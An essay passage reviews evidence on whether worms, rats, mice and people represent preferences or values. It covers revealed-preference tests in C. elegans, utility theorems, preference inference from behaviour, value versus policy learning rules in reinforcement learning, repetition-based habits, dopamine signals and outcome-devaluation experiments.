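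Fruit flies have passed a test that is much harder to pass by luck. Katzen and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Arbuthnott and others in which male flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, two strains at a time. Their choices ranked all ten strains without a circle. As with the table for ten foods, random choices would do this only about once in ten million attempts. But the test involved no amounts, so it can't show whether more is better. The males also might have been responding to a single graded trait, such as size, which would be enough to put the strains in order.

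### Where the worm's preference lies

The worms favoured a food almost entirely by keeping their heads on its side for longer, and they pumped at almost exactly the same rate in both foods. How long the head stayed on each side depended on how far it swung each way. So whatever produces the worm's consistent choices does it by making some head bends deeper than others.

Katzen and colleagues looked for the cause in AWC, one of the 12 pairs of sensory neurons at the front of the worm that respond to bacteria. AWC becomes active when the smell of food disappears. It responded more strongly to removing *Comamonas* than to removing *Bacillus*, and training increased only its response to the removal of *Comamonas*. It also became active when the researchers switched the stream from *Comamonas* to *Bacillus*, although food was present throughout, and it quietened when they switched back. It could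 follow switches every two seconds, about as fast as a worm bends its head. Earlier experimenters had found that artificially activating AWC cuts a head bend short. AWC may therefore cut short the bends that take the worm into the worse food.

Worms with a mutation that impairs AWC and another pair of neurons, ASE, still preferred *Comamonas* when untrained, but training had no detectable effect on their preference. So the learned part of the preference probably depends on one or both of these pairs. If AWC is responsible, training may work partly by changing how the worm senses a food, as it seems to have done in the locusts that came to prefer an odour.

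The researchers also tested whether AWC represents utility, which the findings above don't show. They alternated the two foods at each of the seven combinations of densities and measured how much AWC's activity changed with each switch. The size of the change was not significantly correlated with the utility of the mixture that worms had chosen at those densities, or with their preference for *Comamonas*. In their published replies to reviewers, Katzen and colleagues report testing 18 further economic quantities without finding a match. AWC's activity changed most when the two foods were about equally dense, where density doesn't indicate which food is better. The researchers suggest that AWC signals changes in relative food quality, as defined by the worm's past experience.

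This is weak evidence that the worm has no representation of utility. Each correlation was calculated from only seven points, so it had to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. One reviewer thought the trained worms' results suggested a link with preference. The researchers also recorded from only one of the 12 pairs, and a utility signal could be spread over several pairs or lie deeper in the nervous system.

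The mechanism that Katzen and colleagues propose doesn't need such a signal. In their model, some sensory neurons extend a head bend when food improves, and others cut it short when food gets worse. If the combined effect grows steadily with the difference between the two sides, the head spends more time in the better food, the share curve rises, and the choices satisfy the axiom. The utility function takes the total amount eaten of each food as its inputs, but no neuron in the model tracks either total. Like the bacterium adjusting its tumbles, the worm responds to moment-to-moment changes, and the mixture it "chooses" is the cumulative result of its head bends over 12 minutes.

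### The reviewers' doubts

In comments published by *eLife*, one reviewer suggested that the worms might simply be moving towards a stronger smell rather than trading off two goods, because *Comamonas* might give off more of some attractive odour. Katzen and colleagues replied with a chemical analysis in which *Bacillus* gave off more of every known attractant than *Comamonas*, as well as a compound that is toxic to worms. They also pointed out that worms raised on either food pump more slowly when they first meet the other, which would be odd if the two smells differed only in strength. The reviewer accepted that this was indicative but still considered the simpler explanation possible.

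The reply makes it less likely that a single odour explains the worms' choices, but it has little bearing on whether worms represent preferences. A worm could smell two different foods and bend its head in response to both without representing the value of either.

Another reviewer objected that people in these experiments make one choice from a menu, while a worm samples both foods for 12 minutes and makes many small choices. Katzen and colleagues answered that Samuelson's original theory concerned amounts bought over a period of time. An economist can study the contents of a full shopping trolley without knowing the order in which the items were added. This seems right as a defence of the test, but it also shows how little the test reveals about the process of choosing, because the analysis leaves out how the totals were reached.

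The same reviewer asked what the worms were maximising, and the researchers don't know. The worms usually ate a mixture of the two foods. A worm maximising its intake of *Comamonas* would have stayed on that side as much as it could, and one maximising total intake would have stayed in the denser food. Maximising growth would have had nearly the same result as maximising total intake, because worms grow at rates of 0.50 and 0.43 on the two foods, too small a difference to make up for any of the density differences tested. The worms may benefit from variety or from monitoring both sides, but a clamped worm can't stop waving its head, so it will eat a mixture whether or not it benefits.

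The paper and the replies differ in emphasis on the main question. According to the paper's abstract, worms behave as if they maintain and try to maximise "an underlying representation of subjective value". In the replies, Katzen and colleagues insist that they conclude nothing about biological mechanisms from the worms' consistency, because revealed preference theory does not address mechanism. Their evidence supports the second position.

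### Worms that choose in circles

Other experiments have found inconsistent choices in the same species. Katzen and colleagues cite two from 2019. Iwanir and others found that worms' choices between pairs of attractive odours are generally transitive, but with many exceptions. Cohen and others found that adding a third option usually leaves the preference between two odours unchanged, again with many exceptions.

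*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* attributes the worm's inconsistent choices to the way odours interact within a sensory neuron. One odour can change the neuron's response to a second odour more than the second changes its response to the first. Suppose that odours X, Y and Z on their own produce responses of 10, 8 and 6, but that Z halves the response to X whenever both are present. X then beats Y by 10 to 8 and Y beats Z by 8 to 6, but Z beats X by 6 to 5. The worm's choices are circular even though each odour on its own produces a fixed response, and the inconsistency arises in the sensory neuron, before anything could compare the options. If such interference explains the inconsistent choices, they are no better as evidence about stored values than the consistent ones.

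A more recent study, *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, extends the economic approach to effort. Worms chose between food that was easy to eat and food that was hard to eat, and they devalued the food that was hard to eat, as economic models predict. The researchers identified a plausible mechanism, which is that worms leave patches of the two foods at different rates. Here too an economic formula describes the outcome well, and the behaviour producing it is a simple response to the food the worm is in.

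### What a utility theorem establishes

Afriat's theorem guarantees that a mathematician could write down a utility function to fit any record of choices that satisfies the axiom. It does not show that the chooser has such a function inside it, and many functions will fit any such finite record.

An imaginary worm shows that an animal can maximise a function without computing it. The worm divides its time between two streams in proportion to the density of the food in each. With *Comamonas* at density 3 and *Bacillus* at density 1, it spends three quarters of its pumps on *Comamonas*, and eats 2.25 units of it and 0.25 units of *Bacillus*. This mixture maximises √C + √B, where C and B are the amounts eaten. It scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, while an even split of pumps would score about 1.93 and *Comamonas* alone about 1.73. The worm's split also gives the highest score at every other pair of densities.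 The function belongs to the family that Katzen and colleagues fitted, with β and ρ both at one half. The worm maximises it just by staying longer where the food is denser, without taking square roots or comparing mixtures.

The better-known theorems about risk also leave open whether the agent calculates anything. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, including completeness and transitivity, then one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. Since the agent need not calculate this average, economists often read the theorem as a claim about agents that choose as if they were maximising it.

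A consistency result still rules out mechanisms that would have produced contradictions on the budgets tested, and it lets an observer summarize many choices in a couple of numbers. But if a steadily rising response to food is enough to satisfy the axiom in the worm, then satisfying it is not in itself evidence of anything more elaborate in a monkey or a person.

### Any behaviour maximises something

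Even this modest content depends on an assumption about what the options are. The inconsistent shopper bought four oranges one week and four apples the next. Suppose someone defends him by saying that he likes expensive fruit. Four oranges when oranges are expensive are then a different option from four oranges when they are cheap, so the shopper never turned down in one week what he chose in the other, and his choices no longer contradict each other.

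The trick works for any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation. We can assign a number to every possible complete history of the world, including everything the agent senses and does. A history gets 1 if the agent always acts in it as it actually would in that situation, and 0 otherwise. The agent then perfectly maximises this utility function, however it behaves. A stone also maximises a function of this kind, which assigns 1 to the histories in which it behaves like a stone.

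The claim that an animal maximises *some* utility function over whole histories is therefore trivial. The numbers in such a function are only a copy of the agent's policy, so nobody could use them to predict a choice without already knowing what the agent would do. The claim becomes testable only when there are limits on what the function may depend on. Katzen and colleagues allowed it to depend only on the amounts of two foods, with more always better, and a worm's choices could have failed to fit any function of that kind.

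In *Phylogenetic Economics*, the philosopher Schulz (2024) also compares economic models of choice by their predictions. He observes that one can fit every major model to all the existing data after the fact, but that the models don't all predict the same data in advance. The worm's utility function has not yet met this standard, because the researchers fitted it to all seven combinations at once and did not test the 11 budgets for which they had predictions.

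Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann took the problem further in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which examines whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, an observer has to explain their behaviour with both a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Different pairs can produce the same policy, meaning the same behaviour in every situation. A worm that heads for *Comamonas* may want it and be good at getting it, or it may want to avoid it but always choose the worst action for doing so. It may also want nothing and have a planner that produces the same movements whatever the reward function. Even a complete record of the worm's policy can't distinguish these three explanations.

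Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, even though the second and third pairs look contrived. Given the policy, a short extra instruction is enough to specify a pair in which the agent wants nothing, or one in which it wants exactly what it does. Turning a competent agent into a perverse one requires little more than negating both the reward and the planner. These odd pairs are therefore about as simple as the simplest pair that fits, and may well be simpler than the one that describes what the agent really wants. An observer needs some further assumption about how the agent plans, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

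Natural selection doesn't determine what a worm wants either, because a worm that wanted to starve and always failed would leave as many offspring as one that wanted to eat and always succeeded. If there is a fact about which kind a given worm is, it must depend on how the worm is built. It might depend, for instance, on whether the worm has an internal state representing the value of *Comamonas*, which an experimenter could change on its own and so alter many different choices at once.

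## Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

An animal may be able to learn which of several actions brings the most reward without an internal state of this kind to record what each action has brought. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, some learning rules keep an estimate of each action's reward, while others change only the tendency to take each action. Both kinds of rule can lead to the choice of the most rewarding action.

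### Two rules for learning from reward

Suppose a rat can press a left lever, which gives one drop of juice, or a right lever, which gives three. A value learner keeps a number Q for each lever and updates it after each press:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here a is the lever the rat pressed, r is the number of drops it got, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. If α is one half, each press moves the estimate for that lever halfway towards the number of drops the rat just got. The learner then presses the lever with the higher Q, but occasionally tries the other.

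A policy learner keeps a weight H for each lever. The weights fix π(a), the probability of pressing lever a:

π(a) = e^H(a) / Σ e^H(b), where the sum runs over all the levers.

With two levers, equal weights give a probability of 50% each, and a lead of 1 gives the leading lever 73%. After a press of lever a, the learner changes the weight of a and of every other lever b:

H(a) ← H(a) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(a))

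H(b) ← H(b) − α(r − r̄)π(b)

The term r̄ is a running average of the reward from all presses, on every lever. When a press earns more than this average, the rule raises that lever's weight and lowers the others, and it does the opposite when a press earns less. Computer scientists call this a policy-gradient rule because, on average, it moves the weights in the direction that increases expected reward fastest.

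The table shows both learners over the same four presses, with α set to one half. Both Q values and the running average start at 2, and the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward.

| Press | Drops | Q left | Q right | H left | H right | Policy learner's chance of pressing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Left | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 62% |
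| Right | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.46 | 0.46 | 71% |
| Right | 3 | 1.5 | 2.75 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Left | 1 | 1.25 | 2.75 | −1.03 | 1.03 | 89% |

Both learners now favour the right lever. With more presses, the Q values will approach the payoffs, 1 and 3. The gap between the weights will keep widening as the chance of pressing right gets closer to 100%, and the weights won't approach the payoffs or any other particular numbers.

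Suppose each lever gives ten more drops, and the Q values and the running average start at 12. The Q values will approach 11 and 13. The weights will take the same values as in the table, because the rule uses only the difference between a reward and the average.

### Four actions and one surviving weight

The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, use policy learning as part of a wider argument that brains often choose without computing values. They imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may come to always choose the third action, or always the fourth, and either habit is optimal. If it settles on the third, its weights may end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0.

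In this illustrative example, nobody could work out from the weights 0, 0, 1 and 0 that the second action yields twice as much reward as the first, or that the fourth yields as much as the third. The fourth has a weight of 0 only because the learner happened to take the third more often early on, and the third's lead grew.

The loss matters when conditions change. Suppose the third action stops yielding a reward. A value learner that has stored values of 1, 2, 3 and 3 for the four actions lowers its estimate for the third after one unrewarded attempt and switches to the fourth. The policy learner's weight for the third action also falls, but its other weights don't favor the fourth action over the first or second, so it has to explore again.

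### What a critic represents

The running average is a very simple version of what computer scientists call a critic. In an actor-critic system, the actor holds the weights that select actions, and the critic learns a value V for each situation, which is the total future reward to expect from there. After each action, the critic calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent was in and s′ is the one it has reached. A positive error strengthens the action the agent just took and raises V(s), and a negative error does the reverse. The critic can therefore reinforce a step that brings no juice itself but leads to a better situation.

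In Hayden and Niv's example, a beginner choosing at random gets 2.25 drops on average, so the critic's value for the situation settles near 2.25. Taking the second action then gives an error of −0.25, and taking the third gives +0.75. As the actor comes to take only the third, the critic's value rises to 3 and the errors disappear.

So the critic represents the value of facing these four actions, not the value of any one of them. Once the actor always takes the third action, though, the critic's 3 is the reward for that action, and an observer who could examine both parts could work that out. Hayden and Niv's conclusion that action values can't be read off the actor or the critic is therefore slightly too strong, although the rewards for the other three actions are lost.

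Neuroscientists have long suspected that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, work somewhat like an actor-critic. Much of the evidence comes from mammals, but *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning* reports that neurons in domestic chicks carry signals suited to learning the values of situations.

Policy learning still needs some form of value, because the rule has to subtract an average from the reward, r. If the same learner works for juice on some days and water on others, it must measure both as amounts of one quantity. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that one could say this about reinforcement learning in general, but they add that the quantity need not have the consistency that economists expect of values. A policy learner therefore has to score outcomes as they arrive, but it can choose an action without looking up a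 stored score for each one.

### People who saw what they had missed

Both kinds of learner come to favour the better option, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by showing people the outcome of the option they turned down. Suppose someone picks the left of two slot machines and then sees that the right one would have paid. A value learner raises its estimate for the right machine without changing its estimate for the left. A policy learner uses the same outcome both to strengthen its tendency to choose the right machine and to weaken its tendency to choose the left.

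Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update*, scanned the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives much of the brain's dopamine, while people did a task of this kind. The reward people got and the reward they missed changed its activity in opposite directions, while the reward they expected had no detectable effect. Li and Daw concluded that the signal was suited to training relative tendencies to act rather than updating a separate value for each option.

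The missing effect of expectation is the weaker part of this evidence, because scans can easily miss an effect. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* later detected one. Striatal activity rose with the difference between the two outcomes and fell with the difference people expected. This supports Li and Daw's view that the signal is relative, but it also suggests that the brain stores how much better one option is than the other, which the weights of a policy learner don't record. Separate action values haven't been ruled out either. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* found signs of prediction errors for both situations and actions in the striatum of people who learned well, although one cluster of the action signals fell just short of significance.

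Recordings from single neurons are also hard to interpret. A neuron that tracks how much better the left option is than the right will become more active when the left option improves, so it can be mistaken for one that encodes the left option's value. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* checked for this and found that only a small number of neurons encoded an action's value alone. Most neurons that seemed to encode an action's value also carried signals related to policy, the value of the whole situation, or both.

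### Options outside their usual pairs

In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (2015), Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues tested how people choose between options they learned about in separate pairs. Their 28 participants learned about abstract symbols in fixed pairs. In a winning pair, one symbol won 50 cents on three quarters of trials and the other on one quarter. In a losing pair, one symbol lost 50 cents on one quarter of trials and the other on three quarters. For half the pairs, participants also saw the outcome of the symbol they hadn't chosen. After four sessions, the researchers showed them every possible pairing of the last session's eight symbols, without feedback, and asked which symbol had the higher value.

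Participants learned to avoid losses just as well as they learned to win. But those who had seen both outcomes during training chose badly in the final test. Over all the pairings, they chose the better symbol from the losing pair more often than the worse symbol from the winning pair, even though the first lost an average of 12.5 cents per trial and the second won 12.5 cents. Anyone who had stored the average payoffs would have done the opposite. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence for policy learning, since participants had learned to pick the first symbol and avoid the second.

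Another result from the same test counts against this reading. During training, participants picked the better symbol about equally often in winning and losing pairs, so a record of past choices alone would not distinguish the better winning symbol from the better losing one. In the final test, participants chose the better winning symbol more often. Palminteri and colleagues therefore think participants stored a value for each symbol relative to the average for its pair, which is something between a payoff and a tendency to choose.

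A winning pair averages +25 cents and a losing pair −25 cents. Relative to its pair's average, the better symbol in either pair is worth +12.5 cents and the worse one −12.5 cents, which would explain the mistake. In the researchers' model, people learn the averages only gradually. For the pairs with full feedback, the learned averages ended up 33.6 cents apart instead of 50, so the better winning symbol still has a somewhat higher value than the better losing one.

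Some policy learners would also put it ahead. In the simplest actor-critic, only the weight of the chosen action changes. If the critic starts at zero, early wins raise both weights in a winning pair and early losses lower both in a losing pair, until the critic has learned each pair's average reward. Palminteri and colleagues compared their model with an actor-critic and report that the results supported their own. Still, a value measured against its surroundings is similar to a weight trained on rewards above the average, and it will often be impossible to tell from choices which one an animal has. On Kacelnik's account, starlings learn how good an option is by local standards, and they could do so with either a value or a weight.

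Hayden and Niv also suggest that policy learning explains why a third option can shift the preference between two others, though they note that some value models explain it too. But in the rule given above, the ratio between the chances of pressing two levers depends only on their own weights, so adding a third lever can change that ratio only through further learning with the third lever present.

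### Habits from repetition alone

A policy learner still needs reward to tell it which actions to strengthen. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed that habits form without even that. Influential computer models had treated a habit as a stored action value that an animal learned from past rewards. The model in *Habits without values* returns to an older idea, that doing something in a given situation directly strengthens the tendency to do it there again. In its simplest form, the rule is

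A(a) ← A(a) + ε(x − A(a)),

where A(a) is the strength of the habit of doing a in that situation, x is 1 if the animal has just done a and 0 if it did something else, and ε sets the speed. With ε at 0.1, ten repetitions in a row take a new habit from 0 to 0.65, and twenty take it to 0.88. An animal that turns left on 80% of occasions will end up with a strength of about 0.8 for turning left, whether the turns brought food or nothing. Reward doesn't appear in the formula.

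On this view, a habit can persist after its outcome loses value, because the habit holds no record of what the outcome was worth. In The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), Shenhav said that if habits depended on value, learning that an outcome was no longer worth having should be enough to change them. According to the article, the researchers tested their model in computer simulations, not on living animals.

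Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues later tested the idea in people. For *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), they varied how often participants made a response separately from how much it was worth. In the test, participants showed stronger habits for responses they had made more often in training. Habit strength measured this way had little relation to measures that define habits by value, which suggests that researchers have been using the word "habit" for at least two different things.

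### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

If repetition alone strengthens habits, the brain needs a teaching signal that compares what the animal does with what it usually does in that situation. This signal is an action prediction error, the term x − A(a) in the formula. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report finding one in mice.

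A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard half a second of mostly low or mostly high tones. It then went to a port on the left or right, and got a small drop of water if that was the correct side for the sound. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse got water and dipped when it didn't. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine barely responded to water but rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

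A signal that simply accompanied movement would do this too, but the tail's signal also depended on how predictable the movement was. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how fast or how far they turned did not account for most of the decline. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound, and it grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, which the mice had no habit of responding to. Unexpectedly large or missing rewards had no significant effect on it, and neither did tripling the water at one port.

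Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choices, on trials where the sound called for a movement to the side opposite the stimulation. The light didn't change the choice on that trial, but over the session the mice became biased towards that side. The same stimulation at the outcome didn't produce this bias, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it. This is strong evidence that dopamine in the tail can strengthen a response without making its outcome more attractive.

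Repetition can't teach the task by itself. A simulated learner with only the repetition rule went left and right equally often at first, and kept doing so. One with only an actor-critic did learn, and one with both systems learned faster, because repetition began to help once the choices had become consistent. Real mice fit this pattern. Eleven mice with the tail region destroyed before training learned more slowly than ten controls and never did as well. In intact mice, briefly silencing neurons in the tail region had little effect early in training, but the effect grew consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

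In the researchers' model, the actor's weights fade once rewards stop being surprising, so the tail controls a well-practised choice. The critic keeps its values, but the choice no longer depends on them. In one version of the model, the critic treats "moving left after a high tone" as a separate situation, and a value for that situation is very nearly a value for the action. So even a system with something close to action values may not use them to choose.

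Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats, such as puffs of air, and have proposed that it signals errors in predicting danger. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threat in their mice, and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals. Their stimulation had no detectable unpleasant effect, which is some reason to doubt that threat explains their results. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues found that dopamine in two other parts of the rat striatum tracked errors in predicting neutral cues (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, 2025). So a dopamine signal that drives learning is not enough to show that an animal is learning values.

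The mouse's habits are linked to value only through their history, because the mouse first repeated those movements to get water. One could say that the habits therefore store value indirectly, and Greenstreet and colleagues say something similar. But they also cite work on the corresponding region in primates, where associations between stimuli and actions lasted more than 100 days without any reward.

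### Whether the weights are preferences

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, calls the weights of a policy learner "preferences". If the name is accurate, a policy learner represents its preferences and lacks only a record of payoffs.

The name is partly accurate, because the weights rank the actions, the system uses them to choose, and an engineer can distinguish them from the rest of the system. If each action has the same weight wherever it appears, a learner that always takes the highest-weighted action is as consistent as the device that stores one number per food.

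But the ranking is reliable only among options that the learner met together. Suppose it trains in one cage with levers that pay 1 and 2 drops, and in another with levers that pay 8 and 9. The gap is the same in both cages, so the learner will end up with the same weights in each if its running average starts midway between the two payoffs and the sequence of presses is the same. If it is then offered the 2-drop lever against the 8-drop lever, it will favour the 2-drop lever. Its choices across all four levers may be consistent, yet it gets six fewer drops each time it makes this choice. If it instead keeps separate weights for each cage, it resembles the device with a table of pairs and has no entry for the new pair.

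The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much better an action is. In the first example, the gap between the levers' weights grew from 0.5 to more than 2 in three presses, while the payoffs stayed the same. The gap grew because of practice, so it doesn't measure strength of preference.

Habit strengths are further from preferences. They rank actions by how often the animal has performed them, so in Miller and colleagues' model, an action the animal had repeated for no benefit could outrank one that had always been rewarded. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, a habit strength also works as a prediction, which the animal's next movement can confirm or contradict. It therefore has a clear content, for example that the mouse will go left, but it doesn't represent left as better.

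Neither kind of weight identifies an outcome. A policy learner's weight for a lever would be the same whether the lever gave juice, water or a minute's relief from a bright light, provided that each beat the average by the same amount. If the rat fell ill after drinking the juice somewhere else, the weight would not change until the rat pressed the lever again and tasted the juice. This is why learning researchers test for habits by making the reward unappealing to the animal away from the lever.

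## Actions that follow the current worth of their outcome

In outcome devaluation experiments, learning researchers make a reward less appealing while the animal is away from the lever, then check whether the animal presses less. Rats often press less, and this is the strongest behavioural evidence that some animals represent what they want.

### Spoiling a food away from the lever

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the rats could press the lever again, but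 got no food for it, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. In the first of two experiments, the foods came on separate days, so the rats could have linked the earned food with anything specific to the lever days. In the second, the foods alternated strictly within each session, and the result was the same.

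A stored habit can't produce this result. The habit links the lever and its surroundings to the movement of pressing, and the rats were not pressing while they acquired the aversion, so nothing that happened then would weaken the habit more in one group than in the other. To press less, a rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

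The test has to be run without food because a rat that got a pellet for pressing would taste it and find it disgusting. That would weaken pressing directly, so even a policy learner would slow down within a few presses. With the lever disconnected, the rats learn only that pressing brings nothing, which both groups can learn equally well. Pressing therefore declines in both groups, and the evidence is how much more it declines in the group that finds the pellets disgusting.

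Feeding an animal one food until it has had enough also lowers that food's worth, without making the animal ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test, they had 45 minutes to drink either that flavour or another they knew from outside training. After limited training, the mice pressed less when they had just filled up on the flavour they had earned by pressing than when they had filled up on the other. They had drunk similar amounts of both, so general fullness did not cause the difference.

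### A belief and a desire

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should not explain an animal's action by its mental states unless experiments show that the action rests on a belief and a desire. The animal must believe that the action causes a certain outcome and desire that outcome, and the belief and desire must combine rationally to produce the action. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they defended this position against Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who thought it too strict.

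Devaluation changes the desire but not the belief. To change the belief, experimenters use contingency degradation, described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. A rat first learns to press for pellets, and then the pellets start coming whether it presses or not. The rat still likes pellets, but pressing no longer makes a difference, and it presses less. This is weaker evidence than devaluation because the rat gets food throughout and can learn as it goes. If each press takes a little effort, a policy learner would also stop eventually.

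Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that lacked the belief. A small light had always come before food, and the bird began pecking the light, although the food would have come anyway. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. With no food following the light, the bird gradually lost interest and stopped pecking. The food then returned, and the bird started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

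Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position may still believe that approaching food gets it, because food sometimes comes, as it did about 30% of the time for chicks in a similar experiment. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon resumes pecking after trials on which it got food by *not* pecking, and that a bird that believed pecking brought food should have counted those trials against the belief. This seems a good reply. The bird had learned that the light goes with food, but not what its own pecking does.

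Allen and Bekoff also objected that mental states might cause behaviour that doesn't meet the two criteria. A bee might have a map with content for the bee, even if nothing it does meets them. Heyes and Dickinson answer by asking how anyone could then tell the bee's behaviour from behaviour produced by states without content. It is fair to ask this of someone who claims that the bee has beliefs, but the question gives no reason to conclude that the bee has none.

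The criterion for belief may be too strict in another way. Someone who rakes food closer with a stick, and understands why this works, would find it hard to learn that pushing the food away now brings it nearer, so their understanding of the cause would look like insensitivity to it. According to Seed and colleagues, Dickinson has suggested for this reason that sensitivity to the causal link need not be required, though an animal that fails this test would need to show its causal belief in some other way. He still requires sensitivity to the outcome's current value.

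### Working out an action's worth at the time of choice

Suppose a rat can press a lever, which brings a pellet 80% of the time, or pull a chain, which brings sugar water 80% of the time. These possibilities form a small decision tree, with two branches for the actions and, at the end of each, food or nothing. A rat that plans works out what each action *a* is worth when it has to choose:

worth of *a* now = Σ P(o | a) × U(o, current state)

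Here P(o | a) is the chance that the action leads to outcome o, and U is what that outcome is worth to the rat in its current state, such as hunger or thirst. The sum runs over all the outcomes. If a pellet is worth 5, sugar water 3 and no reward 0, pressing is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 and pulling is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A rat that had only averaged its past rewards would get the same two numbers. Suppose pellets then make the rat ill, away from the lever, and their worth falls to −2.

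| | Planned worth before illness | Planned worth after illness | Stored average after illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press lever (pellets) | 4 | −1.6 | 4 |
| Pull chain (sugar water) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The planner switches to the chain at once. The averager keeps pressing, because its average of 4 doesn't record that the reward was pellets. It will eventually stop, since each unrewarded press lowers the average. If the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, five unrewarded presses take it from 4 to 2.36, just below the figure for the chain. A gradual decline in pressing during the test is therefore compatible with either method, which is another reason to compare groups.

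Computer scientists call this kind of planning model-based, because it uses a model of what leads to what, and they call the use of stored averages model-free. Dayan and Berridge (2014) describe the tradeoff between the two in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. A model takes little experience to learn but a lot of computation to use. With two options at every step, for example, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten steps. Stored averages are available immediately, but they take a lot of experience to build up and more to correct.

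Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain uses both methods and, when they disagree, relies on the less uncertain one. Early in training, stored values are based on too little experience, so the brain should rely on planning. After long training, planning is still prone to errors in its longer calculations but the stored values are accurate, so the brain should use them instead.

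Even with a single lever, a planner has to reason backwards through two steps, from entering the food tray to pressing the lever. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models a simulated rat that gets a reward of 1 if it presses the lever and then enters the tray, and 0 for any other sequence. Poisoning the food changes the reward to −1. Before the poisoning, pressing is worth 1 because the rat can then go and eat. Once the food is poisoned, the rat's best option after pressing is to stay away from the tray, which earns 0, so it has no reason to press.

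### What long practice does

Christopher Adams found soon after the first experiments that rats with much more training kept pressing even after the food had lost its value. Other researchers have repeated this result many times, and it is the main reason for thinking that practice turns actions into habits. The result also fits the proposal of Daw and colleagues.

The effect is less general than textbooks often imply. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions remained sensitive to the value of their outcomes after extensive training, including a classic one in which rats performed two actions for two different foods. Seed and colleagues go further, saying that behaviour always appears to be goal-directed when two options yield different foods. The effect also depends on the response. Overtrained rats have kept pressing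 a lever for a devalued food but pulled a chain less when its food was devalued.

Dickinson's explanation is that a rat pressing constantly no longer experiences periods when it doesn't press and gets no food. Without that contrast, it stops maintaining its belief that pressing causes the food. This would explain why choice protects against habits, since a rat with two actions regularly stops doing one of them. It would also explain why habits form less readily when food depends on the number of presses than when it becomes available at irregular times. Pressing faster clearly brings more food in the first case but makes little difference in the second.

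The effect of long practice has been hard to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits through extended training, in experiments run from 2011 to 2016. Two used a task in which people responded to avoid something unpleasant, and one used a task designed to detect slips of action. The other two used the task with which Tricomi and colleagues had reported success in 2009. Perhaps people form habits too slowly for a laboratory experiment, or notice they are being tested and think about what they are doing.

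Even when people or animals keep responding, they may not be acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the devaluation was too weak. Someone who still likes the reward has reason to keep working for it. Dayan and Berridge suggest another possibility, which they call defocusing. With long training, an animal's representation of watermelon might become a more general one of juicy, pleasant food. An aversion to watermelon would then not affect the general representation, and the animal would keep responding even though it was still planning.

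A rat can fail the test by continuing to press because its habit is strong, the devaluation was weak, or its idea of the outcome is vague. Passing is less ambiguous, because it is much harder to see how a rat could press less for the devalued food, and only for that food, without representing it at all.

### A thirsty rat that doesn't know what it wants

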